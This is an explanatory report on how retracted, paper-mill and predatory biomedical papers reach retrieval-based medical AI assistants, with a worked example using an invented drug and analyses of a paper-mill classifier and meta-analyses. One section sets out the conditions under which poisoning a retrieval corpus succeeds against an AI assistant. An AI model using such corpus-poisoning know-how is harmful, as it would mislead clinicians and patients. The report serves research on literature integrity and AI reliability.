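# Retracted, Paper-Mill and Predatory Publications in the Literature That Medical AI Assistants Search

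## What are these publications, and how does a medical assistant come to read them?

Medical AI assistants are programs that answer questions about health and treatment in ordinary language. Many of them first search a collection of biomedical papers, then write a reply that cites what the search found. This bases the answer on published research, so the answer can be no better than the research in the collection. Some of that research is bad, including studies that journals have retracted, papers that businesses fabricated for sale, and articles from journals that charge a fee and skip peer review. Almost all of it entered the collections for reasons unrelated to AI.

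### Retractions, corrections and expressions of concern

A retraction is a journal's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a guide from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), takes its definition from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. COPE describes retracted work as so flawed that its "findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon". The journal announces the retraction in a separate notice, but the paper itself usually stays online, so people and programs can still find it easily. Journals take down the full text much more rarely. NISO calls this removal and reserves it for cases such as a court order or a danger to public health.

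Most mistakes do not call for a retraction. Under *Corrections and Version Control*, part of the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a journal publishes a correction when an error leaves the direction and implications of the results unchanged, and may retract the paper when the error invalidates its conclusions. When an honest mistake affects otherwise valid work, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version, so a study marked "retracted" may have a usable replacement. PubMed, the free index of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), files the retraction of a single graph or table as an ordinary erratum, according to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, so a program that looks only for retracted papers would miss it.

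An expression of concern is an editor's warning that a paper may have serious problems. COPE revised its advice on these warnings in 2025. Editors should issue one when there are credible doubts but too little information to decide between correction and retraction, or when an investigation will take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The case may end in a retraction, a correction or no change, and sometimes the warning stays in place permanently.

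A retraction does not prove fraud. Vettori and Iudici (2026), in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, compared rheumatology retractions with 15,308 from the rest of medicine. Of those 15,308, about three-quarters involved some form of misconduct, and about 13% came from data errors without misconduct. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, surveyed 97 researchers about the data-handling errors behind their retractions and found that the most frequent cause was inattention. NLM states that PubMed's retraction label does not separate honest cases from dishonest ones.

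### Paper mills and predatory journals

A paper mill is a business that produces fabricated or templated manuscripts, or sells places on the author list. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how mills work. A mill probably starts from a template of ready-made sentences and swaps in a different gene, drug or tumour each time. It adds invented data or reused images, sells authorship to people who may never have met, and sends the manuscript to several journals at once until one accepts. Mills also cite their own papers, possibly because some customers pay for citations too.

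In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) call the definition of "paper mill" nebulous. They argue that some organisations known as paper mills are better described as brokers, which connect the producers of fraudulent papers with journals that will publish them.

In this report, a predatory journal is one that takes publication fees while skipping or faking peer review, the scrutiny by outside experts that normally comes before publication. This definition is narrower than the one that 43 participants from ten countries negotiated in 2019. They defined predatory journals as outlets that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship" and show signs such as false information, poor editorial practice, secrecy or aggressive solicitation (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019, *Predatory journals*). They deliberately left out the quality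 of peer review because outsiders cannot assess it, as even many legitimate journals do not publish their reviews. Nobody has a complete list of predatory journals, and a group of medical journal editors think one is infeasible because new titles keep appearing and old ones vanish (Laine, Babski and colleagues, 2025, *Predatory journals*).

Grudniewicz and colleagues open their paper with a woman with breast cancer whose alternative-medicine practitioner had shown her an article about vitamin infusions. It looked like real evidence to both of them, but her son-in-law, who happened to study scientific publishing, recognised the journal as predatory. An AI assistant that retrieves such an article is in the practitioner's position, but has no one to identify the journal as predatory.

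These kinds of publication overlap, but none implies another. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the 29,956 suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a catalogue record, and the rest carry no retraction label. Mill papers can also appear in reputable journals. Scancar and colleagues found papers that resemble known mill products even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, though they stress that this resemblance is a statistical flag and doesn't prove that any one paper came from a mill. Mills sometimes take over a journal entirely, and an article can then be both a mill product and a predatory publication. An article in a predatory journal may also report honest work by an author whom the journal deceived, and that study could be sound even though nobody checked it.

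Retraction labels are likely to be scarcest in predatory journals, where they are most needed. A retraction requires an editor who investigates complaints, and Laine and colleagues list handling corrections among the duties that these journals neglect.

### How an assistant turns papers into an answer

An assistant writes its answers with a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. A model working offline answers from that training alone. Most assistants built for medical research combine the model with a search, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source assistant of this type in enough detail to follow each step.

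The builder of a medical assistant starts with a retrieval corpus, the collection of documents the assistant will search. For VerifAI, this was a copy of PubMed up to February 2024, with about 36.8 million records, of which some 25.5 million had an abstract (a summary of the paper). The builders then split long abstracts at the nearest sentence break, because the software that compares texts accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the average title and abstract together had 650.

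When a question arrives, two searches run side by side. The keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The semantic search converts the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A passage about "myocardial infarction" can then match a question about heart attacks. VerifAI divides each score by the best score of that search and adds the two:

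score = α × (keyword score ÷ best keyword score) + β × (semantic score ÷ best semantic score)

The builder chooses the weights α and β, which sum to 1. The ten highest-ranked abstracts go to the language model together with the question. The model picks those that seem useful, writes an answer and puts a PubMed number after each claim. A separate program in VerifAI then checks whether the cited abstract supports each claim, a step many assistants lack. Košprdić and colleagues are clear that this step tests whether the answer agrees with its source. It does not test whether the source is true.

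A retraction issued after a model's training ends cannot change what the model has already learned. The builder can delete a retracted paper from the search corpus overnight, but cannot delete it from the model. Searching reduces reliance on trained-in knowledge, as Košprdić and colleagues put it, but does not eliminate it, so a model trained on a retracted study might still repeat its finding after the builder has removed the paper from the corpus.

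### The collections

PubMed abstracts are a common choice because they are free, short and uniform. PubMed Central, also run by NLM, holds the full text of millions of articles, including the methods sections, where a careful reader might notice problems. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are open catalogues that cover every academic field. OpenAlex merges records from sources including Crossref (where publishers register their articles), institutional repositories and a discontinued Microsoft database. Preprint servers such as medRxiv post manuscripts before peer review. General-purpose chatbots with web search can reach all of these, as well as news stories, company pages and standalone PDFs.

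A broader search finds more good research and more rubbish. *Predatory publications in evidence syntheses* identified 459 journal titles belonging to one predatory publisher. Only one was in MEDLINE, the part of PubMed whose journals NLM selects, but articles from 250 of the titles had been cited. A corpus restricted to MEDLINE would therefore have excluded nearly all of that publisher's output, but not the later papers that cite it.

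Whether a reader sees a retraction notice can also depend on whether the product keeps its own copy of the paper or links to the publisher. For MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, librarians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre looked up a retracted breast cancer study. One tool served what appeared to be an old PDF with no retraction mark, while another linked to the publisher's live page, which had a red retraction banner.

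### One question, followed through

Suppose a kidney specialist asks an assistant whether tavorel slows the loss of kidney function in adults with diabetes. The drug and its history are invented for this example. In 2019 a journal published a trial of 240 patients in which tavorel slowed the decline by 40%. In 2021 the journal retracted the paper because the investigators could not produce the patient records.

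The assistant's builder copies PubMed in February 2024, well after the retraction. The PubMed record carries the publication type "Retracted Publication" and a link to the notice, but the abstract may read exactly as it did in 2019. *The landscape of biomedical research* counted 11,756 papers that PubMed flagged as retracted but whose abstracts were intact and contained no word such as "retracted" or "withdrawn". If the builder copies the abstract but not the publication type, the assistant's copy lacks the retraction label. Košprdić and colleagues' description of their own index mentions titles, abstracts, authors, dates and journal names, but not retraction status.

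The publisher may also have put "RETRACTED" in front of the title. This helps if the abstract is short enough to stay in one passage with the title. If the software splits the abstract in two, the warning stays with the first passage and the study's result may end up in the second, unless the developer repeats the title on every passage.

When the search runs, the trial does well on keywords because "Tavorel" is a rare word. Say it scores 18 and the best passage scores 20, which gives it 0.9. It ties for first place on meaning, which gives it 1.0. With equal weights, its total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.95, close to the maximum. The retraction does not affect the total. There are so few papers on the drug that the trial would probably reach the top ten even with a worse score. Narrow questions like this are more likely to return a retracted paper than broad ones, where hundreds of sound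 studies compete for the same ten places.

The model now has ten abstracts, including one for a randomised trial with a clear result on exactly the right question. It writes that tavorel slowed the decline by 40% in a trial of 240 adults, and adds the PubMed number. A checking program like VerifAI's would approve the sentence because the abstract supports it. The specialist sees a real citation and a claim that matches it, and would see the warning only by clicking through to PubMed.

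If the journal had retracted the trial a month after the builder made the copy, there would have been no label to copy. This must be common, because Vettori and Iudici found a median of 17 months between publication and retraction in medicine, so any snapshot will include papers that will later be retracted. If the trial had come from an undetected paper mill, PubMed would show no warning either. And if the builder had filtered the trial out, a 2022 review article that repeats its 40% figure could take its place in the top ten. The review has not been retracted, so it repeats the claim without a label.

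### Why researchers compare this to poisoning

In computer security, poisoning a retrieval corpus means planting false documents where an AI system will find them, in order to change its answers. The attack works only if the search returns the planted passage for the chosen question and the model adopts its claim over whatever the other passages contain. The tavorel trial met both conditions without any attacker. Its abstract matched the question because the trial was about that question, and it looked like strong evidence because its authors had written it for expert reviewers. The scoring formula gives a passage the same result regardless of who wrote it or why, so bad papers are comparable to planted ones and provide a kind of natural experiment in how a corpus full of falsehoods affects an assistant.

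COPE (2024) uses a different word, "pollution", for the output of paper mills. It fits better in one respect, because nobody aimed these papers at the assistant. Mills deceive on purpose, but their targets are editors, reviewers and the committees that count publications. Their papers pile up where data are easy to fake and the pressure to publish is high, as Scancar and colleagues say is true of molecular cancer research. Unlike an attacker, a mill doesn't start from a question whose answer it wants to change, word the passage to suit the search, or revise it after seeing the reply. But its papers often have a journal's name, a PubMed number and a few citations, and an outsider planting a document would struggle to get any of these. The rate at which assistants repeat retracted studies could therefore be higher or lower than the success rate of a deliberate attack.

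## How many such papers are in the biomedical databases, and how did they get in?

Journals have retracted tens of thousands of papers in medicine and biology. Unretracted paper-mill papers are probably far more numerous, but researchers can only estimate their number.

### Formal retractions

Retraction Watch, a news site that also keeps a database of retractions in every academic field, listed more than 68,000 in mid-November 2026. Its *Weekend reads* (2026) put the figure at over 64,000 in April. Some of the increase may be older retractions added late, because staff enter records by hand. When the site's managing editor testified to a US congressional subcommittee in April, Retraction Watch noted that its 2025 total would probably rise as staff finished entering that year's cases.

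Totals also depend on what the compilers count. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* gives more than 130,000 records for a rival database, which covers withdrawn as well as retracted papers and merges several catalogues, including Retraction Watch's. Retraction Watch's data file also contains entries that are not retractions, such as expressions of concern, corrections and papers that journals later reinstated. A builder who uses the file to clean a corpus must first separate these from the retractions.

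Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* counts 28,624 retracted health and basic life science articles in the Retraction Watch data for 2016 to 2025. Journals retracted 6,330 of them because they came from paper mills and 22,294 for other reasons. PubMed gained more than a million papers in each of those years, so this comes to fewer than 30 retractions per 10,000 new papers, though some of the retracted articles may not be in PubMed. PubMed itself labels at least 11,756 papers as retracted, which is the number with intact abstracts in *The landscape of biomedical research*. Estimates across all fields are usually lower. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites studies that range from 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, although the annual rate passed 20 per 10,000 in 2022.

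The largest jump in retractions came from one open-access publisher, Hindawi. After buying it, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years, as Scancar and colleagues recount. This was the main reason retractions in the health and basic life sciences reached almost 8,000 in 2023. Hindawi's total is larger than the 6,330 mill retractions that Bradford reports for the whole decade, presumably in part because many of the Hindawi papers belonged to other fields. The "paper mill" tag in the database also depends on how Retraction Watch's staff read each publisher's notice.

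Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Bradford that retractions have risen mainly because more people are looking for bad papers, much as cancer screening finds more cancers. Oransky and the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne think journals should retract many more papers, though they expect flawed ones to remain a small share of the literature. Mark Hanson, an immunologist who also studies scientific publishing, is less worried and says that "the community just moves on from bad studies". That may be true of specialists, who hear from colleagues which results to ignore, but a study that a field has stopped using can still appear first in search results.

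### A classifier for cancer papers

Estimates of unretracted mill output are much larger than the retraction counts. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over 20 years, and a rate of about 3% for biology and medicine. Journals that have tried to measure the problem report that 2% to 46% of their submissions came from mills.

Scancar and colleagues' own study, published in the BMJ in January 2026, examines one field, cancer research, in much more detail. They trained BERT, a fairly small language model, to recognise papers whose titles and abstracts read like those of known paper-mill papers. They reasoned that mills work from templates, so the wording should make their papers recognisable even when nobody can inspect the data.

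The researchers used retracted papers that Retraction Watch tags as paper-mill products as their examples of mill papers. PubMed held 5,657 of these in June 2025, of which 2,270 were in the researchers' collection of cancer papers. They excluded 68 because the publisher had replaced the original text with the retraction notice, which left 2,202.

They also needed 2,202 genuine papers as controls. Nobody can certify thousands of papers as honest, so they chose groups that seemed unlikely to include mill products:

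- About a third came from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no mill retractions on record.
- Another third came from four prestigious journals (*Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*).
- Another 600 were among the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan.
- The last 101 were by authors at Chinese institutions, all in the same four journals.

They then removed any control that had drawn a complaint on PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published papers.

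The model scored each sentence separately, and the paper's score was the average. Scancar and colleagues set the cut-off to keep false alarms rare. They then ran two tests on papers the model had not seen in training:

| Test | Mill papers correctly flagged | Controls correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers held back from training | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
| Suspected mill papers listed by image-fraud investigators | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

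In a further check, the model flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found wrong gene sequences or misidentified cell lines. The model had no information about those errors. Honest laboratories also make such mistakes, so even an accurate model would probably not flag all of these papers.

Finally they screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and the model flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s. It was highest for stomach (22%), bone (21%) and liver cancer (20%). Small publishers had some of the highest rates, with 67% at one journal, but Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley together published about 108,000 of the flagged papers. The model flagged about 115 papers for each cancer paper that a journal had already retracted as a paper-mill product.

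The screen left out reviews and clinical trials because mills probably use different templates for them. The 9.87% is therefore not an estimate of how many cancer trials are fake, although trials and reviews matter most for questions about treatment. The screen also stops at 2024. The number of flagged papers dipped slightly after 2022, possibly because publishers were catching more of them, because PubMed had not yet added all the recent papers, or because mills had switched to AI-written text that the model doesn't detect.

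### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Some flags are wrong and some mill papers escape, so 9.87% is not yet an estimate of how many cancer papers came from mills. To get one, we need two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of mill papers that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves alone. If p is the true share of mill papers, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

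The first term is the mill papers it caught and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the results of the Retraction Watch test, this is

(0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1) ÷ (0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1) = 0.067

or 6.7% of cancer papers. The results of the second test give 10.4%. Sensitivity was almost the same in both tests, so nearly all of the difference comes from specificity. The table shows what happens at other values, with sensitivity held at about 87%.

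| Specificity | True share of mill papers | Number of papers | Flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.1% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 92% | 2.4% | 63,000 | 79% |
| 94% | 4.8% | 126,000 | 58% |
| 95.6% (Retraction Watch test) | 6.7% | 177,000 | 41% |
| 98% | 9.3% | 245,000 | 18% |
| 99.1% (investigators' list) | 10.4% | 276,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 11.3% | 300,000 | 0% |

Each percentage point of specificity changes the estimated share of mill papers by more than a point, because genuine papers far outnumber mill papers and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. At a specificity of 90.1%, false alarms would account for all the flagged papers. Sensitivity matters less. If the classifier caught only 72% of mill papers, the estimate would rise from 10.4% to 12.6%.

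The Retraction Watch test was also small. It had 12 false alarms among 275 controls, and sampling error in that count gives the 6.7% estimate a range of roughly 3% to 9%.

Scancar and colleagues assume that 10% of cancer papers come from mills and calculate that about 30% of the flags would be wrong. That result matches the error rates from the Retraction Watch test, but with those rates and a true share of 10%, the classifier would have flagged 12.6% of the literature, and it flagged 9.87%. With the same error rates, a true share of 6.7% would produce the observed figure, and about 41% of the flags would be wrong. If the error rates from the second test are more accurate, only 8% of the flags are wrong.

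### Doubts about the controls

The classifier's specificity must vary between groups of papers. In the Retraction Watch test, it wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine papers. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 4.4% of US cancer papers, even if none came from a paper mill. It flagged only 2%, so its specificity on US papers must be at least 98%.

The harder problem is that a model could do well in both tests by learning to spot ordinary Chinese laboratory papers, whether from their English, their usual topics or the kind of journal they were written for. Most of the mill papers the classifier learned from were Chinese, but hardly any of the controls were, and those few had appeared in some of the most selective journals in biology. Papers whose first author worked at a Chinese institution account for 177,907 of the flags, or 68%, and the classifier flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers.

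Scancar and colleagues raise most of these objections themselves. They concede that the model may have learned "linguistic patterns of Chinese scientific writing" and that their choice of controls is open to criticism. Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina (2026) still call the study "timely and necessary" in their BMJ editorial, *AI for detecting paper mill papers*. The study's defence against the charge of bias is that false alarms were rare (39 among 3,375 controls) and that Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers the model missed, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. The second result looks like the reverse of a bias against Chinese authors.

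The second part is weaker than it sounds, because the Chinese share of the missed mill papers should be compared with the Chinese share of all the mill papers in the tests. The 47% also counts the controls, which were about half of the test papers and mostly came from outside China. If nearly all the Chinese papers in the tests were mill papers, they made up around 90% of the mill papers. In that case the model missed Chinese mill papers about as often as any others, and the figure doesn't show how it treats honest Chinese authors. The low number of false alarms doesn't show this either, since the controls included so few ordinary Chinese papers.

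The error rate may be higher for such papers. The second test drew its controls from the Nordic countries and the four prestigious journals, and the model wrongly flagged 0.9% of them. In the Retraction Watch test, which also had Taiwanese and Chinese controls, it wrongly flagged 4.4%. If the error rate for Nordic and prestigious-journal papers was the same in both tests, about 10 of that test's 12 false alarms were among its fewer than 90 Taiwanese and Chinese papers, a rate of around 12%. This is guesswork, because Scancar and colleagues found too few false alarms to identify a pattern. Applying 12% to honest Chinese papers and 0.9% to everyone else's brings the overall estimate to just under 9%.

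If every flagged Chinese paper were genuine, the second test's error rates would still imply about 75,000 mill papers from the rest of the world, or 3% of the cancer literature. That assumption is surely too generous, given how many Chinese mill papers journals have already retracted. A true share between 3% and 10% therefore seems reasonable, though it could be higher because the model can only recognise templates like those it learned from. A better estimate would need a large, hand-checked sample of ordinary Chinese papers, which Scancar and colleagues suggest as future work.

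Even the cautious figures matter for a program that reads ten abstracts at a time. If half of the flags on stomach cancer papers are wrong, 11% of the stomach cancer papers came from mills, and ten drawn at random would include at least one paper from a mill 69% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁰). This is only a rough guide, because a real search is not a random draw and would also return trials and reviews that the study did not cover.

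### The market for authorship

People buy these papers because universities and hospitals reward publication. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses based or registered in India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Three advertised on the messaging app Telegram and the others on their own websites. A typical advertisement gives the article's topic, the target journal or its ranking, and a price for each place in the author list.

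The median price was $788 for first authorship, $676 for second place and $420 for fifth. Prices varied widely between countries, probably according to what local academics can afford, and first authorship ranged from $57 to $5,631. Selling all five places on an article at the median prices would bring in about $3,000. According to an earlier investigation that Richardson and colleagues cite, an editor was offered the same amount for each paper accepted from one mill.

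Customers seem to have little interest in PubMed. Of the advertisements, 12,012 mention Scopus and 5,136 mention Web of Science, two commercial databases that many institutions use to judge researchers, but only 21 mention PubMed or MEDLINE. Mill papers probably end up in PubMed because many of the journals that count for promotion are also indexed there. This fits the view that nobody is aiming them at medical search tools. However, Richardson and colleagues chose businesses whose advertisements were easy to process, and many of the articles on sale were not about medicine.

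The advertisements are also a poor guide to which published papers are fake. Some name journals from Elsevier or Springer Nature, but the finished article often appears somewhere else, and mills change the text to protect their customers. The Russian business noticed that researchers were watching its site and added 17,763 fake listings, with titles taken from already published articles. A blocklist built from that site would have included thousands of papers the business had never sold.

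### Formulaic papers from open datasets

Some mass-produced papers use real data. Governments and research groups publish large health datasets that anyone can analyse. One example is the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which combines interviews, physical examinations and blood tests. An author can pick one exposure and one disease, run a standard analysis, write up the result in a standard format, and then repeat the process with another pair. AI tools can now do much of the analysis and writing.

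The problem is the number of pairs that can be tested, since 100 exposures and 50 diseases make 5,000. Under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 250 would look significant by chance even if no exposure had any effect. An author who publishes one of the 250 without mentioning the other tests has reported a false finding, even though the numbers are real. *AI in research and publishing*, an article from the publisher Springer Nature, describes papers based on readily available open datasets as a new challenge for editors judging quality.

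The dataset behind a paper can be doubtful. In 2026 the data-sharing website Kaggle took down a stroke dataset that Retraction Watch called "problematic", although it did so because of copyright infringement.

A journal has less reason to retract a paper like this than one with invented data, because another researcher could download the same dataset and get the same numbers. The cancer classifier is not much help in identifying these papers either. It flagged under 2% of papers in epidemiology and population studies, but epidemiology papers were also slightly over-represented among the mill papers it missed, so the low rate may reflect missed papers as well as fewer mill papers in the field. Searches about diet, supplements and everyday risks readily turn up this kind of research.

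### PubMed and MEDLINE

Only some of PubMed's records come from journals that NLM has selected for MEDLINE. PubMed also includes records for articles in PubMed Central, and some of those come from journals that NLM has never accepted for MEDLINE. A PubMed listing, which people often treat as a sign of quality, therefore doesn't show that NLM selected the journal for MEDLINE.

A paper can enter PubMed Central because of its funder's rules, whatever journal published it. The US National Institutes of Health and some other funders require the researchers they support to deposit their accepted manuscripts there, so that the public can read the work it paid for. If one of these researchers publishes in a predatory journal, the manuscript still goes into the archive and gets a PubMed record. That record looks much like any other, though its underlying data include a status field that separates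 MEDLINE records from the rest. A builder who copies only titles and abstracts will lose that field, along with the retraction label.

Kwon reports in *Academics Raise Concerns About Predatory Journals on PubMed* that NLM has quality controls but that some researchers want closer scrutiny. Any count of predatory articles in PubMed depends on which list of predatory journals is used. Articles that enter PubMed through funders' rules may be better than predatory articles in general, because a funder has at least judged the research plan, even if no reviewer read the finished paper.

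NLM can reevaluate a journal it already indexes. In October 2026 it was reviewing *Scientific Reports*, the largest journal in PubMed by number of articles. According to Retraction Watch's *Scientific Reports on hold in PubMed while NLM reevaluates journal* (2026), the journal's chief editor wrote that NLM had paused MEDLINE indexing and PubMed Central archiving, so new articles would not appear in PubMed. The editor linked the review to the journal's "significant growth" and gave no other reason. The pause applies only to new articles, so an assistant can still retrieve the old ones.

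Someone building a medical AI assistant may learn little from NLM's decisions to drop journals from MEDLINE. The Scientist's *Oncotarget Journal Cut from Medline* reports that NLM gave no explanation when it dropped the cancer journal *Oncotarget*. The librarian Jeffrey Beall had listed the journal's publisher as possibly predatory and called its peer review "questionable", but nobody could tell from the removal which of the journal's papers to distrust.

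Selecting good journals also does little to exclude the mill papers they publish. In 2022 the cancer classifier flagged nearly 12% of cancer papers (3,383 of 28,991) in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

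## How far do their claims travel once other papers cite them?

When a researcher cites an unreliable paper, its finding appears in a second paper that may have no other faults. If the second paper carries no retraction label, the finding has become a second-hand claim. Such claims can then reach treatment guidelines. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, a meta-analysis combines their numbers into one estimate, and committees use these estimates to write the guidelines. When a journal retracts the original paper, the later documents stay unchanged unless someone corrects them.

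### Citations after a retraction

Authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) collected sentences from PubMed Central's open-access articles that cited any of the 7,813 papers PubMed labelled as retracted as of August 2020. In 13,252 of these passages, the citing article appeared in a later calendar year than the retraction, which gave most authors time to see the notice. Of those, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider found these by searching for words such as "retract" near the citation and checking whether the article also cited the retraction notice. They would have missed warnings worded differently, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

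Most citing articles mentioned the retracted paper only once, usually in the introduction or discussion, and the pattern was much the same before and after retraction. Introductions and discussions are where authors state what is already known, often in one confident sentence that a search tool could easily match to a question. Only one of the 13,252 citing passages was in an abstract, so an assistant that searches full texts will find far more of them than one that searches abstracts. But abstracts seldom contain references, and a review's abstract can repeat a retracted finding without citing the paper it came from.

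Notorious papers are an exception because their retractions get publicity that the retraction of a trial of an obscure kidney drug will not. *The Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 360 (72%) of the 502 works that cited it from 2011 to 2018 documented the retraction.

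Retraction seems to reduce citations. A 1990 study that compared 82 retracted articles with a control group put the reduction at about 35%, according to Manusights' *How often do recent papers cite retracted research?* (2026). *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30% of the cited articles collected more citations after retraction than before, but this comparison is a poor test of whether retraction reduces citations, because a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect any beforehand. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, the median retracted paper had two citations from after the year of its retraction, though one had 844.

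A claim can also spread without a citation to the original paper. Schneider followed one retracted trial in respiratory medicine, and only five of the 112 later citations mentioned the retraction. Lab Manager reports that more than 41% of the rest described the trial in detail. Schneider's team then found 161 further papers that cited 35 of the papers describing the trial's methods or results. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted trial without citing it. A list of papers citing the trial would not include these 23, and a filter that removes retracted papers would let them through.

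### How one trial can change a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis does more than repeat a finding, because it mixes the bad data with good data and reports a single number. The usual method, inverse-variance weighting, gives more influence to trials with more precise results:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

standard error of the pooled effect = 1 ÷ √(sum of weights)

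Suppose the investigators who tested tavorel, the hypothetical kidney drug, could not produce the patient records because they had made the patients up. A review written before the retraction combines their trial with three genuine trials. Patients on placebo lose five units of kidney function a year, so the fabricated 40% slowing is a benefit of two units a year. A negative effect means patients on tavorel did worse than those on placebo.

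| Trial | Patients | Effect (units a year) | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trial A | 60 | −0.6 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Honest trial B | 60 | +0.4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Honest trial C | 120 | −0.3 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Fabricated trial | 240 | +2.0 | 0.50 | 4 |

The three honest trials together give

(1 × −0.6 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × −0.3) ÷ 4 = −0.2

with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from −1.2 to 0.8. There is no sign that tavorel works. Adding the fabricated trial gives

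(−0.8 + 4 × 2.0) ÷ 8 = +0.9

with a standard error of 0.35 and an interval from 0.2 to 1.6. The pooled effect has changed direction and become statistically significant, so the review would conclude that tavorel protects the kidneys.

The size of the shift depends on the bad trial's share of the total weight and on how far its result lies from the others:

shift = share of weight × (fabricated effect − honest pooled effect) = 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1

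If there were ten times as much genuine data with the same average, the fabricated trial would have only 9% of the weight, and the pooled effect would be zero with a narrow interval around it. Small meta-analyses are therefore the most vulnerable, and they are often the only ones available for new or rarely studied treatments.

Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between trials and weights them more equally when their results disagree. A standard version gives an estimate of +0.5 for the four trials, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.9. The result is no longer falsely significant, but the estimate is still in the wrong direction.

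### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, did the same calculation with real reviews. They searched 82,398 citations to 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of the trials. They tried to reproduce the published result of each meta-analysis, succeeded for 3,902, and reran those without the retracted trials.

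| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of the meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% |
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Both changed | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages are adjusted because many of these meta-analyses share a trial or come from the same review. All 3,902 meta-analyses contained a retracted trial, so the study does not show that 16% of all meta-analyses are wrong.

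Some of the meta-analyses described as "reversed" may have had no studies left after retracted ones were removed. Journals had retracted every study in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce. The researchers treated this as a special case of a change in direction and significance, so it could account for most of the 218 meta-analyses in which both changed. Having no valid evidence for a result is a serious problem, but it differs from having remaining trials that show the opposite effect.

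A smaller study by Possamai and colleagues, summarised by GPnotebook, found that significance changed less often, in 18 of 173 meta-analyses (about 10%). Both studies suggest that removing a retracted trial leaves the significance of most meta-analyses unchanged. In Xu and colleagues' data, the risk was higher for small meta-analyses, as expected, because each trial carries more weight in them. The direction of the effect also changed somewhat more often in analyses of harms (11.6%) than in analyses of benefits (8.0%). Side effects are often rare, which makes estimates of them fragile.

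Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, so a check before publication could have caught the retraction. The other 523 came out before any of their trials were retracted, so someone would have had to update them later. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

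Xu and colleagues then looked for guidelines. They took the 68 reviews whose conclusions changed most and found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from them, including consensus statements and position papers. A guideline can cite a review without depending on the part that was wrong, as their own examples show:

- A review of anti-sickness drugs found more nausea with droperidol than with granisetron across 19 trials. Only three trials remained after the retractions, and the difference disappeared. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline cited the review but did not use this result.
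- The same review found that droperidol caused no more dizziness than placebo. Journals later retracted all eight trials behind that finding. The guideline does refer to meta-analyses in its statement that "the safety of antiemetics is well established", though it was describing a whole class of drugs with a great deal of other data.
- A review of fertility drugs found no clear difference between letrozole and clomiphene in the number of dominant follicles (those about to release an egg). Without one retracted trial, letrozole came out slightly ahead. A 2019 Canadian guideline used the review in advising against letrozole's drug class for unexplained infertility. But the difference was a fifth of a follicle, which may not mean more pregnancies.

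The 157 documents are therefore ones that a bad trial could have influenced. Nobody has shown how many recommendations would change, or whether any patient received worse treatment as a result.

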